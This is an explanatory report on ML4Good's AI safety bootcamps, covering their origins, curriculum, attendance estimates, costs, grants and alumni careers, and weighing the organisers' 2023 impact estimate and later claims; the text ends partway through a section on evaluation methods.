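# ML4Good: participant numbers, alumni careers and evidence of impact

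## The first camps and the 2023 impact estimate

ML4Good, short for Machine Learning for Good, runs free residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Each camp brings about 20 participants and a few teachers together in a house for eight to ten days. Its organisers call this work field-building, which means bringing people into a field and supporting them there rather than doing the field's research or policy work. Any impact ML4Good has therefore appears in participants' careers, often long after the camp, and some participants would have entered the field anyway.

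The programme began in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, according to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever Governance bootcamp!* (2025). EffiSciences is a non-profit founded in January of that year to direct scientific research at the century's most pressing problems, including biological risks, climate change and AI. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who led most of its AI teaching, designed the camp's curriculum, according to his website. Carolina Oliveira, who joined ML4Good later, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective at bringing people into full-time AI safety work.

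### What happened at a camp

The first camps were modelled on MLAB, a bootcamp that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, ran in January and August 2022 to teach machine learning to people interested in AI alignment. Ségerie had been a teaching assistant there. MLAB lasted three weeks, and EffiSciences said in its call for applications to the summer 2023 camp that it had condensed the same technical programme into ten days.

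Two teachers worked with 16 to 20 trainees, usually in a rented lodge in the countryside. The trainees coded for about seven hours a day at first. In the evenings the group heard talks from machine learning researchers or went through a summary of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI risk.

An undated French flyer for one of the early camps, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, gives a day-by-day timetable. On the first day, participants learned PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and built an image-recognition network from scratch. On the second, they studied optimisation methods and attacks that fool a trained network. On the third, they wrote their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on the fourth they experimented on language models. They then covered reinforcement learning, followed by interpretability, the study of what happens inside a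 network. They reached the AI safety literature only on day seven and spent the last two days on small projects. Applicants needed strong motivation, a little coding experience and maths at the level of at least one year of higher education. The camp was free, and EffiSciences offered to cover travel as well. By 2026 ML4Good had shortened the camps to eight days and added a governance and strategy track.

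### The estimate of June 2023

On 30 June 2023 Dana, Ségerie and Berthet published *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community discusses its work. They ran the unit, and their post reviews its first year, gives advice for other field-builders, and includes the first figures on what ML4Good had achieved.

By their count, EffiSciences had held two camps in France with 36 participants, 16 of whom (44%) were now "highly involved" in the field.

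The post does not define "highly involved". It does define "highly engaged", which it uses for the unit as a whole and apparently in the same sense, as people who are convinced by the problem and are working on it. That work could be further study, blogging, teaching an AI safety course, an internship, a place at SERI MATS (a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors), policy work at some organisation, "etc." The 16 could therefore include both a student who went on reading about machine learning after the camp and a graduate with a policy job, and the post gives no breakdown. It also reports that students found it hard to take the final step into research, mostly because many could not find a first internship. Much of the involvement in mid-2023 was probably preparation for work in AI safety.

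Their other measure is the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", which counts only work that would not have happened without EffiSciences, in units of one full-time worker. Two people who each give half their time to AI safety because of a camp therefore count as one. Dana and colleagues estimate a total of 7.4 for the two French camps, or 3.7 per camp.

The 7.4 full-time equivalents average about 0.2 for each of the 36 participants, or 0.46 for each of the 16 highly involved participants if all of it came from them. (Both ratios are calculated here and do not appear in the post.) The 0.46 could describe people who worked a little under half-time and would have done none of that work without the camp, or people who worked full-time and had a better than even chance of doing so without it. The post does not report working time and the camp's effect separately, so a reader cannot tell how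 much the estimate discounts for people who were already heading towards this work.

They also describe the result more strongly than their definition allows. The definition covers effort that people will put in over "the coming months", so the figure is a forecast. Yet in explaining how to read their table, they write that "3.7 new full-time persons started working on AI safety" after each event. Under their definition, part of the 3.7 may be time spent studying, and nobody needs to have started a job.

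Dana and colleagues describe no survey, response rate or rule for deciding how much of a person's later effort to credit to a camp. There were only 36 people, and the organisers had lived alongside most of them for ten days, so they may simply have known what everyone was doing. That would make the 16 a reasonable count for June 2023, under a generous definition. Such knowledge would not help much with the 7.4, which depends on a judgement about what each person would otherwise have done. The estimate also covers a short and vague period. "The coming months" could mean three or twelve, and the estimate cannot show whether anyone was still in the field a year later.

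Dana and colleagues were raising money at the time and ended with an invitation to donors, which gave them a reason to present the year well. But they were candid about several of their other activities, and they acknowledged an omission that makes their impact look smaller. They left out the effect of camps that other groups ran with their help, such as the one in Switzerland organised by a Lausanne group that grew out of the first French camp.

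Nobody seems to have publicly tested the estimate when it appeared. Ségerie's list of posts on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, shows the post with 68 points and no comments as of April 2025, so nobody had asked or explained there how the authors reached 7.4.

### What the camps cost

Dana and colleagues put the cost at about €900 per participant and call this far cheaper than MLAB. The total for 36 participants is roughly €32,400, or about €2,000 for each of the 16 highly involved people and €4,400 for each of the 7.4 counterfactual full-time equivalents. The total and ratios are again derived from their figures.

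A cost of €4,400 per new full-time worker would be very low in any field. But the estimate does not itemise the €900, which may cover little more than the house and food, and may leave out teachers' time, travel refunds, curriculum design, and finding and selecting applicants. The estimate also mentions the "great amount of work needed before and during the camps", and in 2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and four employees. Much of that work may therefore never have appeared in a budget.

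Oliveira later told Gaspar that the average camp cost about €30,000, with staff as the largest expense. At that price, the two French camps would have cost €60,000, or about €8,100 per full-time equivalent, nearly double the first result. This may still be too low for 2022 and 2023, since Oliveira thought the early camps probably cost more each, before the organisers had set up their routines.

The other figure in the division is no more certain. The 2023 impact estimate does not specify the number of months, so €4,400 cannot be converted into a cost per year of work, let alone a cost per career.

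### Totals that belong to the whole unit

The same post also gives larger numbers for the AI safety unit as a whole, which are easy to mistake for ML4Good's. The unit had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were "already orienting their careers" towards AI safety research or field-building. Across all its activities, it counted 43 highly engaged people, equivalent to 23 working full time.

The camps account for 16 of those 43 people and 7.4 of the 23 full-time equivalents, about a third. The rest comes from the unit's other work, including its founding. The table has a separate row for "Founders & volunteers", in which Dana and colleagues counted the AI safety work that the founders would not otherwise have done. Including that work is defensible in an estimate of what EffiSciences as a whole added to the field, but it isn't evidence of what happened to people who attended a bootcamp.

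The unit-wide totals are also imprecise. The difference between the 30 and the 43 is unexplained, though it may partly be founders and volunteers, who were not among the students reached. Attendance figures for individual activities add up to about 540, excluding hackathons hosted for another organisation, and some people are counted more than once.

In 2024 EffiSciences set up CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which reused the figure of 30 in a funding request on the grants site Manifund. The request cited two years of field-building, with more than 1,000 students reached and more than 30 people oriented towards AI safety careers, and referred donors to the 2023 post for details. The number of students had grown by at least 300 in a year, while the careers figure had barely changed, which suggests that the team had not recounted it. CeSIA announced the centre on LessWrong that December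 and promised further articles on how it reasons about counterfactuals and evaluates its projects quantitatively, but published no new estimate for the camps.

### The camps beside the unit's other activities

Dana and colleagues judged ML4Good their best programme, and their figures for the other activities support that judgement. The percentages below are derived from other figures.

| Activity | People | Outcome reported | Share |
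|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, two French camps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Turing Seminar, three university courses | 40 | 5 looking to upskill, 2 due to teach the course | at most 18% |
| Educational hackathons, two | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |
| Training days, three | 45 | no count | – |
| Lovelace study groups, four | 20 | "did not work well for upskilling" | – |

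The hackathons, coding contests on how AI systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved. On the same narrow accounting, the camps cost about €2,000 per person. The organisers concede that they spent too much time and money on the hackathons. The Turing Seminar, an accredited course at leading French universities, engaged few students, partly because those who wanted an AI safety internship in France could not find one. The organisers argue that the course was valuable because it gave them credibility with the universities. They concluded from the talks that drawing people in takes one-to-one contact.

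Comparing the percentages overstates the camps' effect, however, because some of the gap between 44% and 2% existed before the first lesson. People who apply for ten days of intensive coding and get through selection are already unusual, whereas one of the two hackathons doubled as a course assignment. In their advice to other organisers, Dana and colleagues say they expect most of the impact to come from a very small number of people, who can often be recognised beforehand by their talent or motivation. They recommend using the training days to select participants for the camps.

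They attribute the camps' success to what they call kickstarting. They think that launching people into the field matters at least as much as teaching them, and that a camp helps above all by making participants see that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. This is also why they thought ten days could replace MLAB's three weeks. They base this on experience and report no measurement that separates the effect of launching people from that of teaching them, although their summary says that the impact "was found" to come as much from one as from the other. The idea is plausible for students who already knew the mathematics but had never met anyone working on AI safety.

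But the camps were short on the assumption that participants would keep learning afterwards in study groups and hackathons, and the unit's record there was poor. In November 2022 it launched the Lovelace groups, four self-directed teams of five, most of whose members had been to a camp. The teams that worked remotely struggled to schedule meetings and soon stopped holding them. Members could ask the organisers for help but did not, and some lost motivation and gave up. The conclusion was that such groups need a set curriculum, weekly meetings and a mentor at least every three weeks. A regular Friday session at the École normale supérieure in Paris worked better, with a talk, a discussion and an afternoon of working side by side. It started with a couple of people, and by June 2023 about 15 were coming each week.

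## How many people have attended, 2022 to 2026

ML4Good does not appear to have published a running total of its participants. Dana and colleagues counted 36 at the first two French camps. For later camps, the few public counts come from participants and from one staff member's recollection. For camps without a count, any estimate has to rely on calls for applications, which do not confirm that a camp went ahead, and on an undated list of completed camps.

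### The camps by year and country

CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists courses that have used the centre's textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. It marks 15 ML4Good camps as completed and gives each a short description, such as "First ML4Good bootcamp in the UK", but no date or attendance. The entries seem to run from newest to oldest, so most can be matched to a call for applications.

Most of the dates below come from those calls. They include EffiSciences' 2023 call for France, *Apply to ML4G Germany* (2023), *ML4Good Brasil* (2024), *ML4Good Summer Bootcamps* (2024), *ML4Good Colombia* (2025), *ML4Good West and Central Europe* (2025), ML4Good's 2025 governance call and *ML4Good Spring 2026 Bootcamps*. ML4Good announced the autumn 2026 camps in a further call.

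Participants have written about four of the camps. Kieron Kretschmar's *Experience report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* (2024) and *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* describe the UK camp of March 2024. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* and *Reflections on ML4Good* describe the 2024 German camp. *Experience report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes the Singapore camp, and *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes a French camp in 2026.

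| Year | Dates | Place and track | Attendance | Evidence that it took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Before July 2023 | France, two camps | 36 in all | Organisers |
| 2023 | 31 July–9 August | France | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2023 | 24 August–3 September | Germany | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2023 | Summer | Switzerland | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2024 | 28 March–7 April | UK (Blackpool) | – | Participants |
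| 2024 | 18–28 June | Europe, country unknown | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2024 | 18–28 July | Brazil | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2024 | 31 August–10 September | UK | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2024 | 23 September–3 October | Germany | 25 | Participants |
| 2025 | March (year inferred) | Europe, perhaps Italy | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2025 | 11–21 April | Colombia | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2025 | 16–26 May | Western Europe | – | CeSIA's list has this or the next |
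| 2025 | 6–16 June | Central Europe | – | CeSIA's list has this or the last |
| 2025 | 17–27 July | France, governance | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2025 | 20–28 September | Singapore | 14 | Participant |
| 2025 | Late in the year (inferred) | Canada | – | CeSIA's list |
| 2026 | 11–19 April | Western Europe, technical | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | 17–25 April | South Africa, technical | – | Announced only |
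| 2026 | 17–25 April | South Africa, governance | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | 4–12 May | France (Lyon), governance | – | Participant |
| 2026 | 6–14 May | Central Europe, technical | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | 1–9 June | Canada, technical | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | 2–10 September | UK, technical | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | 14–22 September | France, governance | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | 26 September–4 October | France, technical | – | Announced only |
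| 2026 | 19–27 October | France, governance | – | Announced only |
| 2026 | No date given | East Asia | – | Expected, not confirmed |

Some of the matches are guesses. CeSIA's entry for a French camp "with international participants" could be the second camp rather than the one in summer 2023. Two entries are labelled as regional firsts, one for South America and the other for Latin America. Brazil is in both regions, so the later entry is probably the Colombian camp, carelessly labelled. The table puts the Canadian camp in late 2025 because the list places it above the Asian one and includes none of the South African camps of April 2026.

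The evidence for a camp in Italy is the weakest. ML4Good listed Italy as a host country in its spring 2025 governance call, but not in its slightly earlier call for Western and Central Europe. No separate call for an Italian camp or participant's account of one has turned up. The Italian camp may have been the "March edition" in an undated ML4Good application form, which was open to people based in the EU and Norway.

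There is even less evidence for 2026. *Spring '26 bootcamps*, a listing on an effective altruism site, places the Western European camps in France and Germany, but the only participant's account is of the Lyon camp. Most of the others have probably taken place, since their dates have passed and earlier calls nearly always led to a camp.

### Were there 12 camps in 2025?

Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, told Gaspar that ML4Good was running 12 camps "this year" and selected about 20 people for each. That makes about 240 people. CeSIA's *Impact* similarly reports that ML4Good reaches "250 students annually".

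The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence because they are probably not independent. CeSIA shares its origins with ML4Good and supplies the camps' textbook, so its number most likely came from ML4Good. Both figures also seem to date from the first half of 2025, since Oliveira spoke of the July governance camp as still to come and CeSIA's page describes another course as starting in mid-2025. The 250 cannot be the total for a year that had already finished, because the five camps the table lists for 2024 would have brought in about 100 people. Both figures are best read as a plan for 2025.

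Only seven camps can be traced for that year, and two of their dates are inferred. An eighth may have followed in Germany. An organiser answering a question under the call for Western and Central Europe thought there would be one by the end of the year but said it was undecided. A comment under *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* confirms a camp in France in 2025, but this could be either the May camp or the July governance camp. The other four or five may have taken place without any public record, or ML4Good may have cancelled or postponed them.

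Attendance in 2025 was between 116 and 134 if only the seven took place, with 14 people in Singapore and 17 to 20 at each of the others. If all 12 took place, it was about 240.

### A range for the total

The public headcounts cover four camps and 75 people, an average of 19. Oliveira mentioned another camp, planned for 30, that 26 people attended, though this could be the German camp of 2024. So "about 20" is a fair description of a typical camp, but attendance can be lower than the number of places. ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application* form is for people who were accepted for an earlier camp but could not come. If a camp for 20 had the same attendance rate as the camp for 30, about 17 people would attend.

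On these assumptions, the total up to the end of October 2026 lies somewhere between 300 and 715:

- The low end counts only the 17 camps with some evidence beyond an announcement. It uses the 75 known participants and assumes 17 people at each of the other 13 camps.
- The high end assumes 36 camps, with 20 people wherever the attendance is unknown. It takes all 12 camps for 2025 and all 11 for 2026, including East Asia. For the years before, it relies on CeSIA's remark in December 2024 that others had "replicated" the camp a dozen times, which with the original makes 13. The table has only ten.

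If exactly the 27 dated camps in the table took place, the total would be between about 470 and 540. The true total is more likely to be in that range than near 300, because the low estimate assumes that almost every 2026 camp was cancelled. It could be higher if there were more camps in 2025 than the seven on record. These are all estimates, which ML4Good could replace with exact figures from its attendance records.

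### Who gets a place

A typical round draws 130 to 150 applications, according to Oliveira. ML4Good invites about 40 applicants to an interview and selects about 20, so roughly one applicant in seven gets in.

Until recently, applicants only had to fill in a written form. ML4Good added the interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge, particularly since applicants can use them to fake motivation. The interview lasts about 15 minutes and has three or four questions. Interviewers care most about what candidates plan to do after the programme, and less about their technical background. Staff read all the applications without using AI.

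Accepted applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to fill in surveys after the camp. The process therefore favours people who already plan to work on AI safety and have time to act on it. About 20 people per round reach the interview and are turned away, and they could serve as a comparison group.

The one-in-seven ratio may not hold for every camp. Oliveira was describing regional rounds in 2025, but in spring 2026 ML4Good set a single deadline for six camps. Some people presumably apply more than once, so adding up the applications would overstate the number of people interested.

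### From students to professionals

The early camps were mostly for students. In January 2024, ML4Good was still recruiting undergraduates and postgraduates from France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Sweden for its June camp, according to *AI Safety bootcamp* (2024), a notice from Valencia's polytechnic university (UPV). This was probably the camp that CeSIA lists as the first to receive funding from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme.

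Other camps were already more mixed. In Blackpool, Kretschmar met undergraduates, experienced postdoctoral researchers, people with full-time jobs in the effective altruism movement, and people who had never heard of it.

By 2025 ML4Good was deliberately recruiting people with work experience. Oliveira said the board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than it had previously thought, and wanted people who could contribute straight away instead of going through several fellowships first. Oliveira added that a range of jobs is easier to fill when not everyone comes from a university. The spring 2026 call asked for "early- to late-career professionals" who could contribute directly in the near term. For autumn 2026 ML4Good wanted applicants who had already taken a first step, such as an online course or a lot of reading.

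The governance track is part of the same change. Its first camp, in July 2025, required no technical knowledge, although Oliveira expected about 40% of the curriculum to come from the technical camps. Four of the ten camps with dates in 2026 were for governance and strategy. A project manager with no background in machine learning wrote the Lyon report, and the others there included lawyers, former consultants and policy researchers.

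The camps also became shorter. Every announced camp with exact dates from late August 2023 to July 2025 lasted ten days. The Singapore camp in September 2025 lasted eight days, as did every camp announced for 2026. The change may have begun earlier, because Oliveira mentioned an eight-day camp before the July 2025 one.

All this makes the total harder to interpret. A student who spent ten days writing neural networks in 2022 and a lawyer who spent eight days on AI policy in 2026 each count as one participant, but they attended quite different programmes, so a success rate from the first group is weak evidence about the second.

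### What a camp costs

Oliveira's average of €30,000 per camp works out to about €1,500 per person for 20 participants. The cheapest camps cost around €22,000 for 20 people over eight days, or €1,100 per person. The most expensive camp Oliveira recalled, the one with 26 participants, cost about €40,000, or €1,540 per person.

The venue is the largest cost after staff, so a camp in the UK is more expensive than one in Brazil or Colombia. Staff numbers also vary. Oliveira mentioned camps with two assistants and camps with four, and the 2024 German camp had five, as well as a cook. Participants pay for their own travel, but those who need help can get up to €180.

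Oliveira would not disclose the annual budget, and it is unclear whether the €30,000 includes a share of the two full-time salaries. If it does not, the full cost per participant is higher than €1,500.

Grants for individual camps point to higher costs, at least in the early years. The main known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker:

- For the Swiss camp of 2023 it recommended CHF 45,165, about $51,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp*.
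- Open Philanthropy recommended £82,300 to an organisation called Dandelion Labs for two UK camps, or about $52,000 each.
- Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024) records €53,000 for that year's German camp, an award that Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024) dates to May.

The German grant comes to €2,120 for each of the 25 participants. The total is well above the €40,000 that Oliveira gave as the highest cost of any camp. The organisers may not have spent the whole grant, or Oliveira may not have known the accounts of camps run by local groups. The gap also fits Oliveira's impression that the early camps cost more.

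### Grants to ML4Good itself

From 2025 the money went directly to ML4Good. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) lists a grant of £114,504 (about $140,000), awarded in January of that year. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's recommendations, records a second grant of £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years. The two grants total exactly £824,000, so a reported total of £824,000 would already include the January grant.

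These sums give a rough check on the number of camps. The January grant, about €135,000, was enough for four or five camps at the average cost. Twelve camps in 2025 would have needed more money, either from the second grant, if it arrived in time, or from another funder. The second grant, roughly €820,000, would pay for about 27 camps, or 13 to 14 a year, if ML4Good spent it on nothing else. After salaries, it could support roughly the 11 camps planned for 2026.

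## What is known about alumni careers

Funders pay for these camps to get more people working on AI safety, but little is public about how many alumni do. The only known figure is from June 2023, when EffiSciences counted 16 "highly involved" participants. Since then, ML4Good has named some places where alumni have gone, and a few participants have written about their camp and their plans.

### Where alumni have gone

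In the call for its autumn camps, ML4Good (2026) names six organisations where alumni have taken up roles: the UK AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since February 2025), the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Its spring call listed the same organisations, but with the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead of the Future of Life Institute. ML4Good's job advert *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor* gives a longer list. The advert is undated but must be from early 2025, since it describes the Brazilian camp of July 2024 as "last summer".

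None of the lists includes job titles, so the table sorts the organisations by their main work, which may differ from the work alumni did there.

| Main work | Organisation | What it does | What alumni did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | MATS | Pairs newcomers with research mentors | Took part in the programme |
| Research | Pivotal | Runs a research fellowship | Took part in the programme |
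| Research | Redwood Research | Studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy | Internship |
| Research | Timaeus | Studies how neural networks develop during training | Internship |
| Research | Mila | Academic AI institute in Montreal | Internship |
| Research | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley group working on AI that serves human preferences | Unspecified role |
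| Research and policy | UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests advanced AI models | Unspecified role |
| Policy | European Commission | The EU's executive, whose AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models | Worked in the AI Office |
| Policy | SaferAI | French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management | Worked there |
| Policy | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spanish-language think tank on global catastrophic risks | Worked there |
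| Policy | Future of Life Institute | American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies | Unspecified role |
| Field-building, policy and research | CeSIA | French centre that teaches AI safety and advises policymakers | Worked there |

ML4Good does not say how many alumni were at any of these places, or when. One person could also account for several of the places listed, for instance by going through MATS and then joining the AI Security Institute. The two 2026 lists are clearly selections, so ML4Good may have left the Center for Human-Compatible AI out of the later one only to save space.

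According to the advert, ML4Good had run 11 camps by early 2025, which at the usual camp size means about 200 alumni. Nine of the twelve organisations in the table were already on ML4Good's list by then. If one alumnus went to each, they would account for less than 5% of alumni. The true share is probably higher, since "many" alumni also went on to programmes such as MATS and Pivotal, according to the same advert. But those programmes are further training, and the three internships are largely training too. Of the nine organisations, ML4Good described alumni as working only at the AI Office, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Observatorio.

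Some of these places are hard to get into, so the fact that alumni got in is good evidence that the camps attract capable people. Jobs at CeSIA are real AI safety work, but they are weaker evidence that other employers value the training, because the EffiSciences team that founded CeSIA may have hired people it had trained.

### The missing follow-up

ML4Good has probably collected some information about alumni careers, since participants agree to complete surveys after the camp and the new instructor's advertised duties included refining the programme using "feedback and participant outcomes". But no published survey results or impact report from after June 2023 were found, so the design of any follow-up and its response rate are unknown.

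The closest thing to a survey result is a claim in the same advert that participants' ratings for recommending the camp are consistently above 9 out of 10. ML4Good does not mention how many people answered or when. If they answered on the last day, the score mostly reflects how much they enjoyed the camp. *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account of the 2024 German camp, describes the final day as "quite emotional" and complains of "endless feedback forms". ML4Good evidently collects plenty of opinions during a camp, but a short survey a year later asking what work participants now do would be more useful for judging its impact.

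### Groups that grew out of the camps

The earliest known outcome in field-building is Lausanne AI Alignment, a Swiss group that grew out of the first French camp. In February 2023 it ran its own camp, apparently separate from the Swiss camp that Open Philanthropy funded for that summer. Participants went from learning the material to organising a camp within months. This is stronger evidence than a name on a list because other people could attend the camp. There is no public record of what became of the group's organisers and participants.

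The February camp brings the number of camps known from before 2025 to 11, which matches the advert. CeSIA's remark about a dozen replications had suggested 13. If 11 is right, the highest estimate of total attendance falls from 715 people to about 675.

ML4Good also credits the Brazilian camp with creating or reviving four field-building groups in Latin America, but it lists five, perhaps counting two of them as one: Argentina, Colombia, AI Safety Brazil, ImpactRio and ImpactUSP, the last at the University of São Paulo. ML4Good does not say in the advert which groups were new, which matters because a revived group already had some people involved. The advert also appeared only about seven months after the camp, too soon to show whether the groups would last. EffiSciences had started its own study groups with similar hopes, and they mostly faded.

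### What participants wrote

Seven participants have written accounts that mention their aims or next steps. Six are full posts, and the seventh, about the 2025 French camp, is a comment by someone who had decided to apply after reading a post about the Blackpool camp.

| Camp and writer | Wanted | Gained | Criticised | Planned next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, March 2024; student finishing a thesis | European contacts, coding practice, a break from the thesis | An interest in governance, new friends | Long days, with unproductive late sessions | Ideas for getting into governance, no firm plan |
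| UK, March 2024; data scientist | Technical skills, especially in interpretability | Those skills, friends, a wider view of useful work | Unfocused preparation, too much interpretability, no wellbeing support | A review of governance options, a reading group, a job application |
| UK, September 2024; software engineer | Contacts, technical knowledge, an area to work in | Progress on all three, career advice | Lectures too technical for some, no check on preparation | Not stated |
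| Germany, 2024; newcomer | A network, technical skills, a view of the options | Time to reflect, friends | Too little technical content, too many forms | Not stated |
| France, 2025; commenter | Not stated | Contacts, friends, a step-by-step plan | Nothing | To follow the plan, which the comment does not describe |
| Singapore, September 2025; undecided about the field | Not stated | Enough encouragement to do more | Nothing | More time on AI safety |
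| Lyon, 2026; project manager | To test the arguments about AI risk and see whether governance was a suitable career | Basic technical vocabulary, contacts | Some material too hard, intense days | A fellowship, governance jobs, public writing |

No later update from any of the seven has been found, although two of them wrote in March 2024, more than two and a half years ago. The data scientist had applied to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, for a job as an AI safety specialist. The project manager was applying to the Talos Fellowship, a route into EU AI policy, and was still unsure whether to work on governance full-time or contribute from a related job. These are the only specific applications in the seven accounts, and their results are unknown.

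A camp can affect a career directly, as when one of the teachers pointed out the vacancy that the data scientist applied for. But it is hard to judge how much credit the camp deserves. The data scientist took an AI safety course in early 2022, came away defeatist and did nothing for a while. Their motivation returned in 2023, probably, they thought, because of ChatGPT and other language models, and they were already studying slowly in their spare time before the camp. They called the camp the "step-change" they needed, and it may well have been.

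Most of the others had also started learning about AI safety before the camp. The student had read two of BlueDot's courses, the software engineer had taken one, and the project manager knew the field from books and podcasts. The Singapore participant comes closest to being someone the camp helped bring into the field. They had doubted whether they should enter it, and learned at the camp that they could contribute without an advanced degree. They reported that they intended to spend more time on AI safety, but not that they had found a job in it.

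Both of the March 2024 writers arrived wanting technical practice and left thinking that governance might be a better use of their abilities. The student had assumed that their background was too technical for governance. The camp plausibly caused this change, since both changed their minds in ten days and attributed it to what they had learned there. A count of people entering AI safety would not capture the change, because both were already interested in the field. Whether it was a good change depends on how well governance suits them and whether the teachers were right about where the field needs people.

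The accounts give little evidence that a camp alone prepares people for a research job. The German participant wrote that nobody becomes "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety in ten days, and the project manager thought the Lyon camp was too short to prepare anyone for alignment research. The software engineer thought the camp was probably wrong for anyone who wanted much deeper technical skill in one specialism, but recommended it as a broad introduction, even to people who had already chosen an area. Participants mostly valued the direction and company. This fits EffiSciences' view that getting people started matters at least as much as teaching them, but the accounts come from a few people who chose to publish, most of whom enjoyed the experience.

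Organisers have tried to make the effect last after the camp ends. At the September 2024 camp, participants committed to specific follow-up actions, and the software engineer wrote their report in a writing group that grew out of these commitments. In Singapore, many participants spent their final project, about ten hours over two days, setting up ways to hold one another to their plans for fellowships or field-building. The Lyon participant used the project time to work on fellowship applications and start their post. EffiSciences' 2023 definition of involvement included blogging, so some of these writers might have qualified as "highly involved" through their posts alone.

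The camp may also harm some participants. The data scientist reported that many, if not most, of the participants in March 2024 struggled emotionally during the camp, often because they felt like impostors. The data scientist did not blame the teachers and still emphatically recommended the camp. But an intense introduction could put some people off the field, and we could only learn how often that happens from a survey that reached people who had left.

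One former participant's personal page, the only one found, describes an eleven-day camp attended by computer scientists, physicists, policymakers and behavioural scientists. It praises the teaching but does not link the camp to any later job. Other personal websites could fill some of the gaps in information about alumni careers.

### A seminar for people who keep their jobs

In September 2026, ML4Good and EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the first European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, a five-day residential course in East Sussex. The 19 participants were senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions, according to *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026). They included lawyers from firms and in-house legal teams, and privacy and compliance staff. The organisers looked for people who were already responsible for such work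 and had little or no previous contact with AI safety events, so a count of new AI safety workers would miss the seminar almost entirely.

The course covered the training and evaluation of advanced AI systems, then agents and safeguards. In each part, participants considered questions they face at work, such as how to assess a system's risks before their employer buys it and where a vendor's safety claims fail.

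The case for training this group is that a company's lawyers, data protection officers or compliance team often have to assess the risk of its AI systems. *musings from a lawyer turned ai safety researcher shortform*, a series of short posts by the seminar's co-leader, describes a panel for privacy professionals where the audience liked the co-leader's talk but struggled to follow its points about AI safety. The co-leader writes that many people in these roles may take "AI safety" to mean a security test of ChatGPT before their company starts using it.

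Hernandez, who previously built a responsible AI programme at an Accenture joint venture, hopes that better-informed staff will write tighter contracts and examine their suppliers more closely. If enough customers do this, AI companies will have a commercial reason to take more care. The argument is strongest for Europe, which by Hernandez's account has no leading AI developers of its own but is a large market for those based elsewhere.

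The seminar could succeed even if all 19 participants stayed in their jobs. Evidence of success would be changes in their work, such as new contract terms, harder questions to vendors, or a purchase that a company delayed or refused on safety grounds. Companies keep most of this confidential, so ML4Good would have to ask participants for examples, preferably after they had been through at least one round of contracts. Hernandez's post appeared on 3 October, within weeks of the seminar, when few such changes could have happened. Even a documented change in a contract might do little to make advanced AI safer, since one customer's terms may have little influence on how a large developer trains or releases its models.

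## How far the impact claims can be trusted

ML4Good has newer evidence than the 2023 estimate. In 2026 it published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It announced the assessment in a comment on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. According to the comment, the assessment includes the alumni survey's response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to non-respondents, the full cost of each outcome, and caveats about the method. The organisers chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni. They had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, but aimed to add one for the next cohort.

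The comment includes none of the assessment's results. The assessment is worth reading before deciding whether to fund ML4Good, because it may correct some of the faults in the older claims (the 2023 estimate and the lists of places where alumni have worked).

### Organisers judging their own work

In the 2023 estimate, the organisers were judging their own camps while raising money.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers in project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks, paid the consultancy Arb Research to evaluate it instead. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) had only 24 survey responses, from about 10% of participants. To get around the bias in who responds, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. For each person who had done more AI safety research after the camp than before, Arb judged whether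 they would have succeeded without the camp. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp.

The evaluators were not fully independent. In a conflict-of-interest statement added after publication, Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's two directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. Still, readers can follow how Arb got from careers to an estimate, which they cannot do for EffiSciences' 7.4 full-time equivalents.

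### A loose definition and a short horizon

In 2023, the "highly involved" category could include participants with a policy job or a blog. BlueDot Impact used a stricter test for its 2022 AI alignment course, counting graduates who were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Using a 2024 survey, about two years later, it counted 123 (37% of the cohort), up from 18 at the start of the course.

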